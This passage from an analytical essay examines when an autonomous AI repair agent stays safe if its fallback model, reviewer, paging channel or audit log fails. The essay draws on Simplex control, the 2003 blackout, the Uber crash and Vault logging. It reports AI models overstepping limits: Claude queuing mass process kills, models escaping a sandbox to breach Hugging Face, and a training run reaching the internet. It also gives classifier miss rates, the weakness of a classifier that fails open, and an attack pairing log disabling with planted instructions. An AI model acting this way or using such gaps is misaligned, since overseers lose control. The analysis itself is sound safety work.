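If the acting model fails, the system could switch to another. In AWS's guidance on building agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a fallback chain, a list of alternative models to try when the main one is unavailable. In its example, the system switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and weaker model. AWS warns against letting quality fall silently and recommends telling users when it has dropped.

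Under the functional reading of the all-healthy rule, a fallback model changes the term M to (M1 ∨ M2), provided that M2 can do the job. AWS suggests giving up on a dependency after triggers such as errors in half of all requests within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row. These triggers detect whether a model is responding, but not whether its replacement chooses repairs well enough to act alone.

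A weaker model should count as healthy for a particular action if letting it act does less expected harm than waiting. Let q be the probability that the model chooses a harmful repair, H the cost of a harmful repair and W the cost of waiting for an engineer. If every other repair solves the problem, acting costs qH on average, so the model should act only if

q < W / H

Suppose the main model chooses a harmful repair in 0.5% of incidents and the weaker one in 3%. For a change to a database, a harmful choice might be 50 times as bad as waiting. The limit is then 2%, and only the main model passes. For a restart, a harmful choice might be only 20 times as bad as waiting. The limit is then 5%, and both models pass.

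The operator can estimate q by replaying past incidents with the fallback model. To be 95% confident that q is below 2%, the operator would need to replay about 150 representative incidents without the model making a harmful choice. An operator that has not done this has little basis for calling the fallback model healthy, even if the model answers promptly. The model can still write a diagnosis for the engineer.

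Fallback chains also need to distinguish refusals from failures. If an organization's own policy check refuses a Claude Code request, current versions do not send the request to a fallback model, because the refusal concerns the request's content. Some earlier versions could send it. The repair agent would make the same mistake if it treated "the readings conflict, so do not restart" as an error and kept trying weaker models until one returned a decision to restart.

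The last link in a chain need not be a language model. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes agents that plan how to restore electricity after an outage. If a model call fails, returns badly formed output or selects an action outside a prepared set, a fixed program takes over. To choose among candidate plans, it gives each plan p a score:

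S(p) = λ₁L(p) + λ₂N(p) − λ₃V(p) − λ₄I(p)

Here L is the amount of load restored, weighted by importance, and N is the number of critical loads, such as hospitals, that are restored. V and I measure violations of voltage limits and line-loading limits. The operator sets the four weights, and the program picks the plan with the highest score.

This works without a model because the set of possible actions is already fixed. However, the formula only subtracts points for a violation, so a plan that overloads a line could still score highest by restoring enough customers, unless an earlier step has removed such plans. The fallback also starts only when the model's output is missing or invalid, so a valid but poor choice goes through.

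### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The strongest counterexample to the first argument is the Simplex architecture from control engineering, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it before the complex one can do irreparable damage.

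*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that the same guarantee would hold if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

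Checking a command to a moving machine is harder, because there may be no quick test of whether the command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states for this check. Admissible states meet every safety constraint and operating limit. Recoverable states are a subset of these, and if the simple controller starts in one, it can keep the machine within that subset from then on.

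With 𝓡 for the set of recoverable states and x′ for the state predicted at the end of the next control period, the decision module switches to the simple controller when

x′ ∉ 𝓡

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a one-step prediction of this kind. Another common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a safety margin and switch when the current state leaves the smaller region.

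The switch has to happen before the machine reaches the edge of the admissible states. As Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, explains, nobody can prevent a collision by braking just before the car hits the wall. Take a car that approaches a wall at speed v, with a simple controller that only brakes, at a deceleration b. Every position short of the wall is admissible. A position is recoverable only if the distance d to the wall is at least the braking distance:

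d ≥ v² / 2b

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 m/s², the braking distance is 40 metres. Suppose the complex controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The decision module can therefore allow the command only if the wall is at least 42.8 metres away. At 42 metres the car can still stop, but it could not after the proposed command, so the simple controller has to brake now.

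For more complicated machines, Sha's method finds an ellipsoid of states inside the limits. If the machine starts inside the ellipsoid, the simple controller keeps it there. The decision module uses the ellipsoid's surface as the boundary. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft where the secondary one could take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows how simple the safety controller can be with the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a predefined roll and pull-up.

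Simplex is a counterexample to the third premise wherever engineers can compute the recoverable region. The simple controller follows fixed rules, and the engineers know in advance when those rules are safe. Losing the complex controller then reduces performance but not safety.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. Simplex therefore keeps an all-healthy requirement for these two small components, which engineers can verify, but exempts the complex controller, which they cannot verify.

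*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty of applying Simplex to AI agents to the fact that language models fail through errors of reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit errors in logic. But the switching condition depends only on where a command would lead, whatever caused the error. Finding the recoverable region is a more serious obstacle, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies it as a constraint on switching logic even for physical machines. Equations of motion predict where a car will be in a tenth of a second, but there are no comparable equations for predicting what an arbitrary command will do to a company's servers.

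Parts of the repair agent's job do allow something similar. Restarting a web server is recoverable if it has saved its data and a second server can carry all the traffic, because a simple program can redirect traffic if the restart fails. Deleting the only copy of a database cannot be undone. An operator could list the actions that have a tested recovery method and write code to check the conditions for each. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, borrows the same separation by having an independent evaluator judge each action a model proposes, but it does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees. The operator's list would also lack them unless someone had verified the conditions and the recovery program.

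A machine in motion also cannot handle a missing verdict the way Claude Code does, by doing nothing. Some recent versions of Simplex verify whole sequences of commands as the machine runs, and use a stored safe sequence if the check times out. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) describes a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. Crenshaw had the vision system report its confidence in each car's position, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. Stopping was safe there because nothing depended on the cars arriving.

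### A model that is available and wrong

The all-healthy rule does nothing about a model that passes its health checks and then chooses badly. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which some clusters run software, and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. The model was available the whole time, and the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a case that apparently ended worse, a 13-hour AWS outage after one of Amazon's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment, though Amazon blamed human error.

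A reviewer is only a partial defence because it can also be wrong. In Anthropic's first account of auto mode, the classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. Later, in 2026, the safety company Apollo Research attacked an updated classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The two tests used different kinds of action, so the difference between 17% and 7% does not measure improvement.

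These tests measure whether the classifier blocks dangerous actions, not whether it detects bad reasoning. Claude Code's own classifier requests omit the acting model's explanations, so that a persuasive one cannot sway the verdict. They also omit the results of commands, which might contain hostile text. Suppose the repair agent reads that server A is out of memory but restarts server B. If the operator has authorized restarts of both, the command looks legitimate, and the classifier does not receive the memory reading that would reveal the mistake. An operator can attach extra context to a result, but must predict what the classifier will need.

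Reviewers can also check the reasoning step by step. *VReAct* (2026) proposes separate verifiers for an agent's requirements, plan and individual steps, with a fixed program that enforces their verdicts. In a pilot of 47 runs on ten questions, two versions without verification answered none and ran until they hit a limit. A version with verification but no planner answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot shows that verification can make an agent stop deliberately, but not that the agent answered correctly or declined the right questions.

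Outages may account for only a small share of the harm that gets past a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is unavailable for a fraction u of the time, misses 17% of harmful actions when it works, and the system lets everything through when it does not. The share of harmful actions that get through is then

0.17 × (1 − u) + u

If the reviewer is down 1% of the time, 17.8% of harmful actions get through, and outages cause only about 6% of those. The rest pass while every component is healthy. Halving the miss rate would therefore reduce harm far more than eliminating the outages.

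That calculation assumes that outages happen at random. An attacker who could cause them would get every harmful action through a reviewer that failed open. Causing an outage might not be difficult, since a long enough conversation can leave Claude Code's classifier unable to check an action.

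## When the system cannot notify people

If the reviewing model is down, an engineer can review a repair instead, but only if the agent can reach one. The argument for letting the agent act at all, which engineers call a safety case, therefore depends partly on the paging channel. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

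The repair agent's safety case might rely on an engineer catching the agent's occasional bad repairs before they do much damage. In the middle of the night, the engineer will know about a repair only if the system pages them. If the paging channel fails, the safety case can't assume an engineer will catch mistakes, so it no longer supports autonomous repairs. How much this matters depends on how much of the agent's safety comes from people stepping in at short notice.

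### Six steps from event to response

A page prevents damage only if software detects the event, sends a message and delivers it, and a person reads the message, understands it and acts in time. Health checks usually cover only the first few of these steps. The table applies this to the test page described earlier, which the agent sends to a spare phone every five minutes.

| Step | How it can fail | Does the test page cover it? |
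|---|---|---|
| Detected | The agent does not notice that its restart made things worse | No |
| Sent | The paging company rejects the agent's password | Yes |
| Delivered | The page waits in a queue | Yes, as far as the spare phone |
| Read | The engineer is asleep with the phone on silent | No |
| Understood | The page gives an error code but not the server's name | No |
| Acted on in time | The engineer needs 20 minutes to log in and the damage takes five | No |

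If p₁ to p₆ are the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that a page leads to a useful response is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose the three software steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and the three human steps succeed 95%, 90% and 90% of the time. The product is 76.7%. Making the software perfect would raise it only to 77.0%, so an operator who wants better oversight should work on the human steps first.

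All six steps must also finish within the time available. A channel can pass every test and still miss that deadline when too many messages arrive at once, as happened when Waymo's robotaxis sent more confirmation requests than staff could promptly answer.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost its control-room alarms almost two hours before a blackout spread across a wide area of the United States and Canada. The alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's buffers. No new alarms appeared on the operators' screens or in the alarm log. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

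| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarms fails, and the stalled program moves to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line disconnects at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
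| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line disconnects at 88% of its rated load |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line disconnects at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects and the uncontrollable cascade begins |

The first three lines to go all touched trees that had grown too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

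Both server failures triggered automatic pages to the computer staff, who started work but did not tell the control room. When they restarted the main server, its start-up check passed even though the alarm program was still frozen, because this weakest kind of health check tested only whether every expected process was running. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were appearing again.

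American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, phoned at 14:32 to ask about the Star-South Canton line, which had briefly disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. AEP phoned again at 15:19 to confirm the event. FirstEnergy's operator answered that without any alarms he saw no problem. The lack of alarms, caused by the broken alarm system, thus gave the operators a reason to reject accurate information from outside.

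The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, received signals when FirstEnergy's lines disconnected. Its screens showed them as changes to individual circuit breakers, and operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. The operators did not recognize the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line as significant. MISO also had software that could warn of overloads before they happened, but it was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had turned off its automatic five-minute runs to fix a data problem and forgot to turn them back on. After a colleague noticed, incorrect data about another line still kept the software from working.

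These delays used up the time FirstEnergy had to respond. Under the industry's operating rules, it had 30 minutes after the first line failed to reduce the load on its other lines so that no single further failure would overload them. That period ended at about 15:35, seven minutes before anyone in the control room is known to have recognized the computer problem. The task force modelled cutting 500 and then 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and concluded that doing so would have saved the Sammis-Star line. By 15:46, FirstEnergy would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts, and even that may have been too late.

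### What the all-healthy rule would have changed

Withdrawing autonomy under the all-healthy rule would have done little in Ohio, because people were already in control. One automated function, which adjusted power plants to match demand, stopped anyway while both servers were down. The task force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout.

The rule could have done serious harm if it had applied to everything on the grid that acts without human approval. Protective relays automatically disconnect lines and generators to prevent physical damage. They act on electrical measurements and do not need the control room's alarm software. Disabling them because the alarms had failed would have left the equipment unprotected.

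The health check that triggers the rule would have been more useful than the rule itself. With an end-to-end test every five minutes, like the repair agent's test page, FirstEnergy's operators would have known of the failure by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first line was lost. The control system was still collecting valid measurements, and the task force notes that operators who know their alarms are out can still monitor the grid, though slowly, by checking displays one at a time. Knowing about the failure would also have made AEP's calls harder to dismiss.

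Even if the operators had known about the failure, they might not have prevented the blackout. The trees would still have been tall enough to touch the lines, and the task force found that FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse what would happen if another line failed and had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and inaction of people and organizations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. A health check can alert people to the loss of their alarms, but they also need a plan for working without them.

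### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact

In Tempe, Arizona, an alert reached a person who could do almost nothing with it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigator, gives these timings:

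| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The system detected the woman early but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from her and travelling at 40.5 miles per hour.

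Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Even without the delay, the alert would have sounded only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a driver who needed one second to react would have had 0.2 seconds left to brake. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but the operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

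The all-healthy rule would have let the car keep driving, because the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Testing the alert would not have helped, since the sound played as designed. The safety case was flawed because it relied on a person to respond in less time than people need.

After the crash, Uber relied less on that person. Its system had not been designed to brake hard when braking could only lessen the impact of a collision, and Uber had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. Uber made both Volvo functions available again and changed its own system to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when it could not avoid a collision.

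### OpenAI's paging and pause rules

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted rules under which whether a training run may continue depends partly on how people respond to a page. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* describes the incident that prompted the rules. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools.

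OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires models at least as capable as one called Sol to be monitored during all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools. The company is stricter with Astra, a model that might have critical hacking abilities, and monitors it whenever it uses tools.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive,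 so the default is to stop, as with a check that fails closed.

Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. OpenAI later replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A pause within an hour of that alert would have come more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already understood, and the replay did not test whether people would interpret the alert correctly.

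A real incident in September is better evidence of how quickly people respond. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. That is quick, but an agent with internet access can do a lot in 18 minutes.

Most of the resources go to deciding when to page someone. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varies substantially between workloads. Detection also depends on what the model reveals, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motivations or goals.

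OpenAI has since changed when the checks run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as of late October. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the first detectors, because these are so sensitive, and go straight to a reviewing model. That model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes earlier work to free up space. A long turn could therefore go unchecked for some time, and OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

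To rely less on people to stop a run, OpenAI published guidelines in September recommending an alert that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The run then pauses even if the engineer is asleep, though the investigation has to wait. By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of the command.

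OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also connect monitoring to the wider argument for continuing a training run. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

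These published rules and accounts don't cover what happens to a run if the monitoring system itself goes down. OpenAI requires monitoring for certain runs, so continuing one without it would presumably break the rules, but it is unclear whether the run would stop automatically or how soon anyone would notice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states a general principle that if one layer of protection fails, others should prevent harm, limit it or alert people. This could justify either pausing an unmonitored run or letting it continue behind the remaining layers, whereas the all-healthy rule would require a pause.

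### When immediate notice matters

Immediate notice is of little use for some actions. If the repair agent deletes temporary files that no program needs, an engineer can read about it in the morning. If it redirects traffic to a second server, the engineer can reverse the change later, as long as it does little damage in the meantime. A car braking in an emergency or a relay disconnecting a faulty power line has to act before a person could respond. Requiring a working paging channel before any of these actions would add delay or danger without giving people a real chance to intervene.

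Notifying people after a system acts can still let them stop or prepare for what happens next. Nobody could have usefully approved the relay's action when the Harding-Chamberlin line touched a tree at 15:05, but an immediate alarm would have given FirstEnergy's operators 26 minutes before the second line failed and an hour before the cascade.

A rough calculation shows when this matters for the repair agent. Suppose an unrepaired fault costs the company $1,000 an hour. The agent's diagnosis is wrong 2% of the time, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis breaks a server, which costs $10,000 an hour until an engineer intervenes. If paging works, the engineer intervenes after 20 minutes. If paging fails at 3 a.m., nobody intervenes until 8 a.m. The table gives the average cost of each choice, including one in which the agent keeps acting on a wrong diagnosis and breaks another server every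 ten minutes.

| Choice | Paging works | Paging has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the engineer | $333 | $5,000 |
| Make one repair | $67 | $1,000 |
| Keep making repairs | $100 | $15,500 |

One repair costs a fifth as much as waiting in both columns. Losing the paging channel prolongs both a bad repair and the original fault. By morning, repeated repairs cost three times as much as waiting because the number of broken servers grows through the night. On these figures, the agent should make one repair and then stop until an engineer responds.

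The calculation assumes that the agent's diagnosis is as reliable as usual when paging is down. If one network fault has both disabled paging and corrupted the agent's readings, the diagnosis could be wrong much more often. If it were wrong more than 10% of the time, even a single repair would be worse than waiting.

Much of the cost of waiting comes from the engineer not knowing that the agent has stopped. An agent that has lost its only paging channel cannot tell the engineer, but an outside service that monitors its test pages could phone the engineer when they stop arriving. If that took 11 minutes and the engineer needed another 20, waiting would cost about $500 instead of $5,000.

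## When the system cannot keep a log

When the paging channel fails, a bad repair does more harm because nobody comes to fix it. A failed log store has no such immediate effect, because people mostly read logs after something has gone wrong. If the log store fails at 3:00 and the agent restarts a web server at 3:01, the restart is as likely to work as it was before the failure, yet the all-healthy rule forbids it. Four arguments could justify the rule here: people need logs to undo errors, live monitors read them, accountability depends on them, and an attacker who can disable logging could otherwise act unseen.

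### Four arguments for stopping

A log is more useful for undoing some actions than others. Suppose the agent raises a program's memory limit from 4 to 8 gigabytes and the change causes trouble. An engineer can reverse it quickly only if some record holds the old value. A restart has no old value to restore, and the server itself shows when it last started.

The earlier cost example gives a rough threshold. With paging working, waiting for the engineer cost $333 on average. If the missing log adds x minutes to the 20 that the engineer needs to end a bad repair, one repair costs

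0.02 × $10,000 × (20 + x) / 60

This is more than $333 once x exceeds 80 minutes. An engineer would rarely lose that much time because a restart wasn't recorded, but easily could because a configuration change wasn't.

The agent may need the log before any engineer does. If it has restarted a server twice without success, it should try something else or give up. But if the agent then crashes and starts again with no record of those attempts, it could restart the server twice more.

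Live monitors also read logs within seconds. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* advises operators of Vault, the company's software for storing passwords and encryption keys, to set alerts on unusual log entries, such as a spike in refused requests or a change to the logging settings. A monitor might read the repair agent's log and page the engineer after three restarts in ten minutes. Without the log, the engineer would not be paged. That missing notification is a good reason for the agent to stop, but an operator can remove the reason by sending each event directly to the monitor as well as to the log store.

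The accountability argument concerns what an organization can reconstruct later. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company AI agents, lists the evidence needed, including who the agent acted for, which policies applied, which tools it used and what resulted. It recommends that an agent fail closed, escalate or narrow its action when this evidence is incomplete. It also notes that logs can prove what happened without proving that any control worked.

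Accountability is a weak reason to stop the agent during a short, random outage. If the log store is down for 30 minutes a month, about 0.07% of the agent's repairs would go unrecorded, and the organization would lose little by not learning from them. Accountability is a stronger reason when a single event can lead to a serious dispute over who was responsible.

Regulators have accepted that reason for cars. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which steers a car and controls its speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Each car needs a recorder that logs when the system was active, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it detected a collision, among other events. These records let investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The driver can activate the system only if the recorder is working. If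 the recorder fails during a journey, the system must generally prompt the driver to take over immediately, and if the driver does not respond, it brings the car to a standstill.

The car can steer without the recorder, so the regulation requires a handover, and possibly a stop, only for the sake of a record. The handover is fairly easy because the system also requires a driver who is in the seat, belted and available. It is harder for the repair agent, whose engineer is usually asleep.

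However often logging fails by accident, an attacker who can fill a disk or block a network connection can choose which actions go unrecorded. They could disable the log store, then plant instructions in a file the agent reads that trick it into deleting a database. An older version of HashiCorp's *Audit devices* gives this reason for Vault's strictness, warning that ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack".

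This argument is the strongest of the four when the action is one an attacker would want to hide, such as reading passwords or deleting data. It is much weaker for restarting a web server that holds no data of its own. The rule also lets an attacker stop all repairs by breaking the log, and it does not protect against someone who alters the records while the log store keeps passing its health checks.

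### Write first, then act

A health check shows only that the log store worked a moment ago. To make sure that no action goes unrecorded, the agent has to log each action before taking it:

1. Write the intention, for example "restart web server 3 because memory use is at 97%".
2. Wait for the log store to confirm that it has saved the record.
3. Restart the server.
4. Write the result.

Here, writing the record is itself the health check, because it tests whether the log store can save the record that matters. The store must not confirm a record until it is on a disk, preferably on another machine, because a power cut can erase records that are still in memory.

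The table shows what remains if the agent crashes at each point.

| When the agent crashes | In the log | The web server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the store saves the intention | Nothing | Untouched |
| After the store saves the intention, before the restart | Intention only | Untouched |
| During the restart | Intention only | Possibly down |
| After the restart, before the store saves the result | Intention only | Restarted |
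| After the store saves the result | Intention and result | Restarted |

Three of the five crashes leave the same log, which records an intention but no result. An engineer who finds this log knows which server to inspect, but not what happened to it. Comparing the server's last start time with the time of the intention usually shows whether the agent restarted it. If the agent logged only after acting, a crash just after the restart would leave a restarted server and an empty log.

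When the agent comes back, it can safely repeat some unfinished actions without knowing how far they got. Setting a memory limit to 8 gigabytes twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding 4 gigabytes twice raises the limit by 8. Intentions should therefore describe the desired end state where possible.

The store can also fail without the agent crashing. If it saves the intention but its confirmation gets lost, the agent must not act, and the log holds an intention that was never carried out. If the store fails after the restart, the agent cannot undo the restart and can only keep the result somewhere else, start no new repairs and try to save the result again later. Writing the intention first therefore guarantees a record of every attempted action, but not of every result.

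This guarantee also holds only if the agent cannot skip the first two steps. A safer design gives the only credentials for restarting servers to a separate program, which writes the intention itself and acts only after confirmation. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can work this way because every change goes through one central server.

Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three ways for that server to write its audit log. In "blocking-strict" mode, a request fails if the server cannot record it on arrival. In "blocking" mode, the default for log files, the server waits for the write, but a failed write does not cancel the request. In "batch" mode, the default for sending records to an outside service, the server buffers records and sends them later.

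Strict mode works only if the operator has configured the server to record requests on arrival. A sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation omits that stage for every request, perhaps to avoid duplicate entries. If an operator copied that configuration and turned on strict mode, strict mode would have no effect.

### How Vault refuses requests

Vault applies a logging precondition to nearly everything it does. According to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, it sends a record of each request and each response to every enabled audit device, which can be a file, the operating system's log service or a network connection. At least one device has to save the record, or Vault refuses the request. With two devices, L₁ and L₂, the condition is

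L₁ ∨ L₂

This is the functional reading of the all-healthy rule, with a second device as a spare.

The precondition applies only once someone has enabled an audit device. A new Vault installation has none enabled, so it answers requests without recording them. Vault also exempts a few requests from auditing, including health checks and the command to seal Vault, which locks its secrets. An operator can still seal Vault in an emergency when its log is down. The repair agent's stop command should have the same exemption.

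The spare helps only if the broken device returns an error. When a disk is full, for example, the write fails at once and Vault can rely on the other device. A device that hangs returns nothing, so Vault keeps waiting. The older *Audit devices* page states that if any device hangs, all requests hang, even if another device has already saved the record.

HashiCorp's current *Audit logging* page no longer makes this distinction, and a reader could take it to mean that one working device is always enough. But *Recover blocked audit devices*, another current HashiCorp page, still warns that requests do not complete while an enabled device is blocked. It uses "blocked" both for devices that return errors and for those that hang. The documentation for OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, keeps the two failures separate.

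A second device can therefore make Vault less available. Suppose each device independently returns errors for a fraction e of the time and hangs for a fraction h. One device makes Vault unavailable for e + h of the time. Two devices make it unavailable for approximately

e² + 2h

If e is 1% and h is 0.1%, adding the second device cuts unavailability from 1.1% to about 0.2%. If e is 0.1% and h is 1%, adding it raises unavailability from 1.1% to about 2%.

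With a time limit, a log write that stalls returns an error instead of hanging. HashiCorp's *Socket audit device* gives a default limit of two seconds for writes over a network connection, and setting it to zero removes the limit. A two-second wait is long for a password store that many programs consult constantly, though it hardly affects an agent that makes a few repairs a night.

*Vault become slow/unresponsive when one of 2 audit devices is getting slow*, a user's post on HashiCorp's forum, describes a Vault server that logged to a local file and to a remote security system. In February 2025, the remote system began timing out and produced about 8,000 error messages in 20 minutes. The local file still worked, so Vault kept running, but it became so slow that the user's monitoring could no longer collect its measurements.

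The user considered switching the remote device to UDP, a network protocol that sends data without checking that it arrives. This could fix the slowness, but HashiCorp warns that Vault may then silently lose any number of records while requests still succeed. Even TCP, which does check, can lose one record when the connection breaks. HashiCorp therefore recommends pairing a UDP device with one that does not use the network. The user already had such a device, so the switch might have been reasonable, as long as nobody treated the remote copy as complete.

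Vault can also write successfully to a log that nobody will read. If someone deletes the log file while Vault has it open, Vault keeps writing to the deleted file without detecting the deletion, according to an older HashiCorp support article based on a version from 2017. An end-to-end check would reveal the problem.

Conversely, a device can pass a test but reject a real record. In an example from HashiCorp's recovery guide, a request to list many certificates produces a log entry too large for the operating system's log service. A short test record would fit, so a health check could keep passing while these requests failed. Logging each intended action before taking it avoids this mismatch, as long as the entry for the result is not much larger than the entry for the intention.

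Failing to log a result is less of a problem for Vault than for the repair agent. If Vault does the work for a request but can't log its response, it can still withhold the password or certificate from whoever asked. The agent can't hold back a restart in the same way, because the restart takes effect before there is any result to log.

### The recovery trap

If Vault's only audit device is a file on a disk that has filled up, the operator has to free or add disk space from outside Vault, after which Vault resumes immediately. HashiCorp's guide says that adding a second audit device or moving the log file to another disk will not work. Both require requests to Vault, which cannot carry them out because it must log them first.

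The 2017 support article describes an emergency workaround for a network audit device. The operator edits the server's address file so that the log's address points to the server itself, then starts a simple program there to receive the records. Vault accepts the program as its audit device, so the operator can log in and disable the faulty one. An intruder with the same control over the server could do this too and discard the records.

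The repair agent can have a similar problem. It may be able to clear a full disk by deleting temporary files, but if the disk belongs to the log store, the agent cannot record that it intends to delete them. An operator could reserve a little disk space for emergency records, or let an engineer clear the disk by hand.

Windows has an optional setting that shuts down the computer if it cannot record security events. Microsoft's *Audit* documentation describes how to recover by signing in, archiving the log if desired, clearing it and resetting the option. This works because neither signing in nor clearing the log requires free space in the log.

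Preventing a full disk is easier than recovering from one. HashiCorp recommends putting audit files on their own disk partition, so that other programs cannot use up the space, and monitoring how much space remains. It also recommends using two audit devices of different types, at least one of which forwards its records to a remote system.

### What standards and laws require

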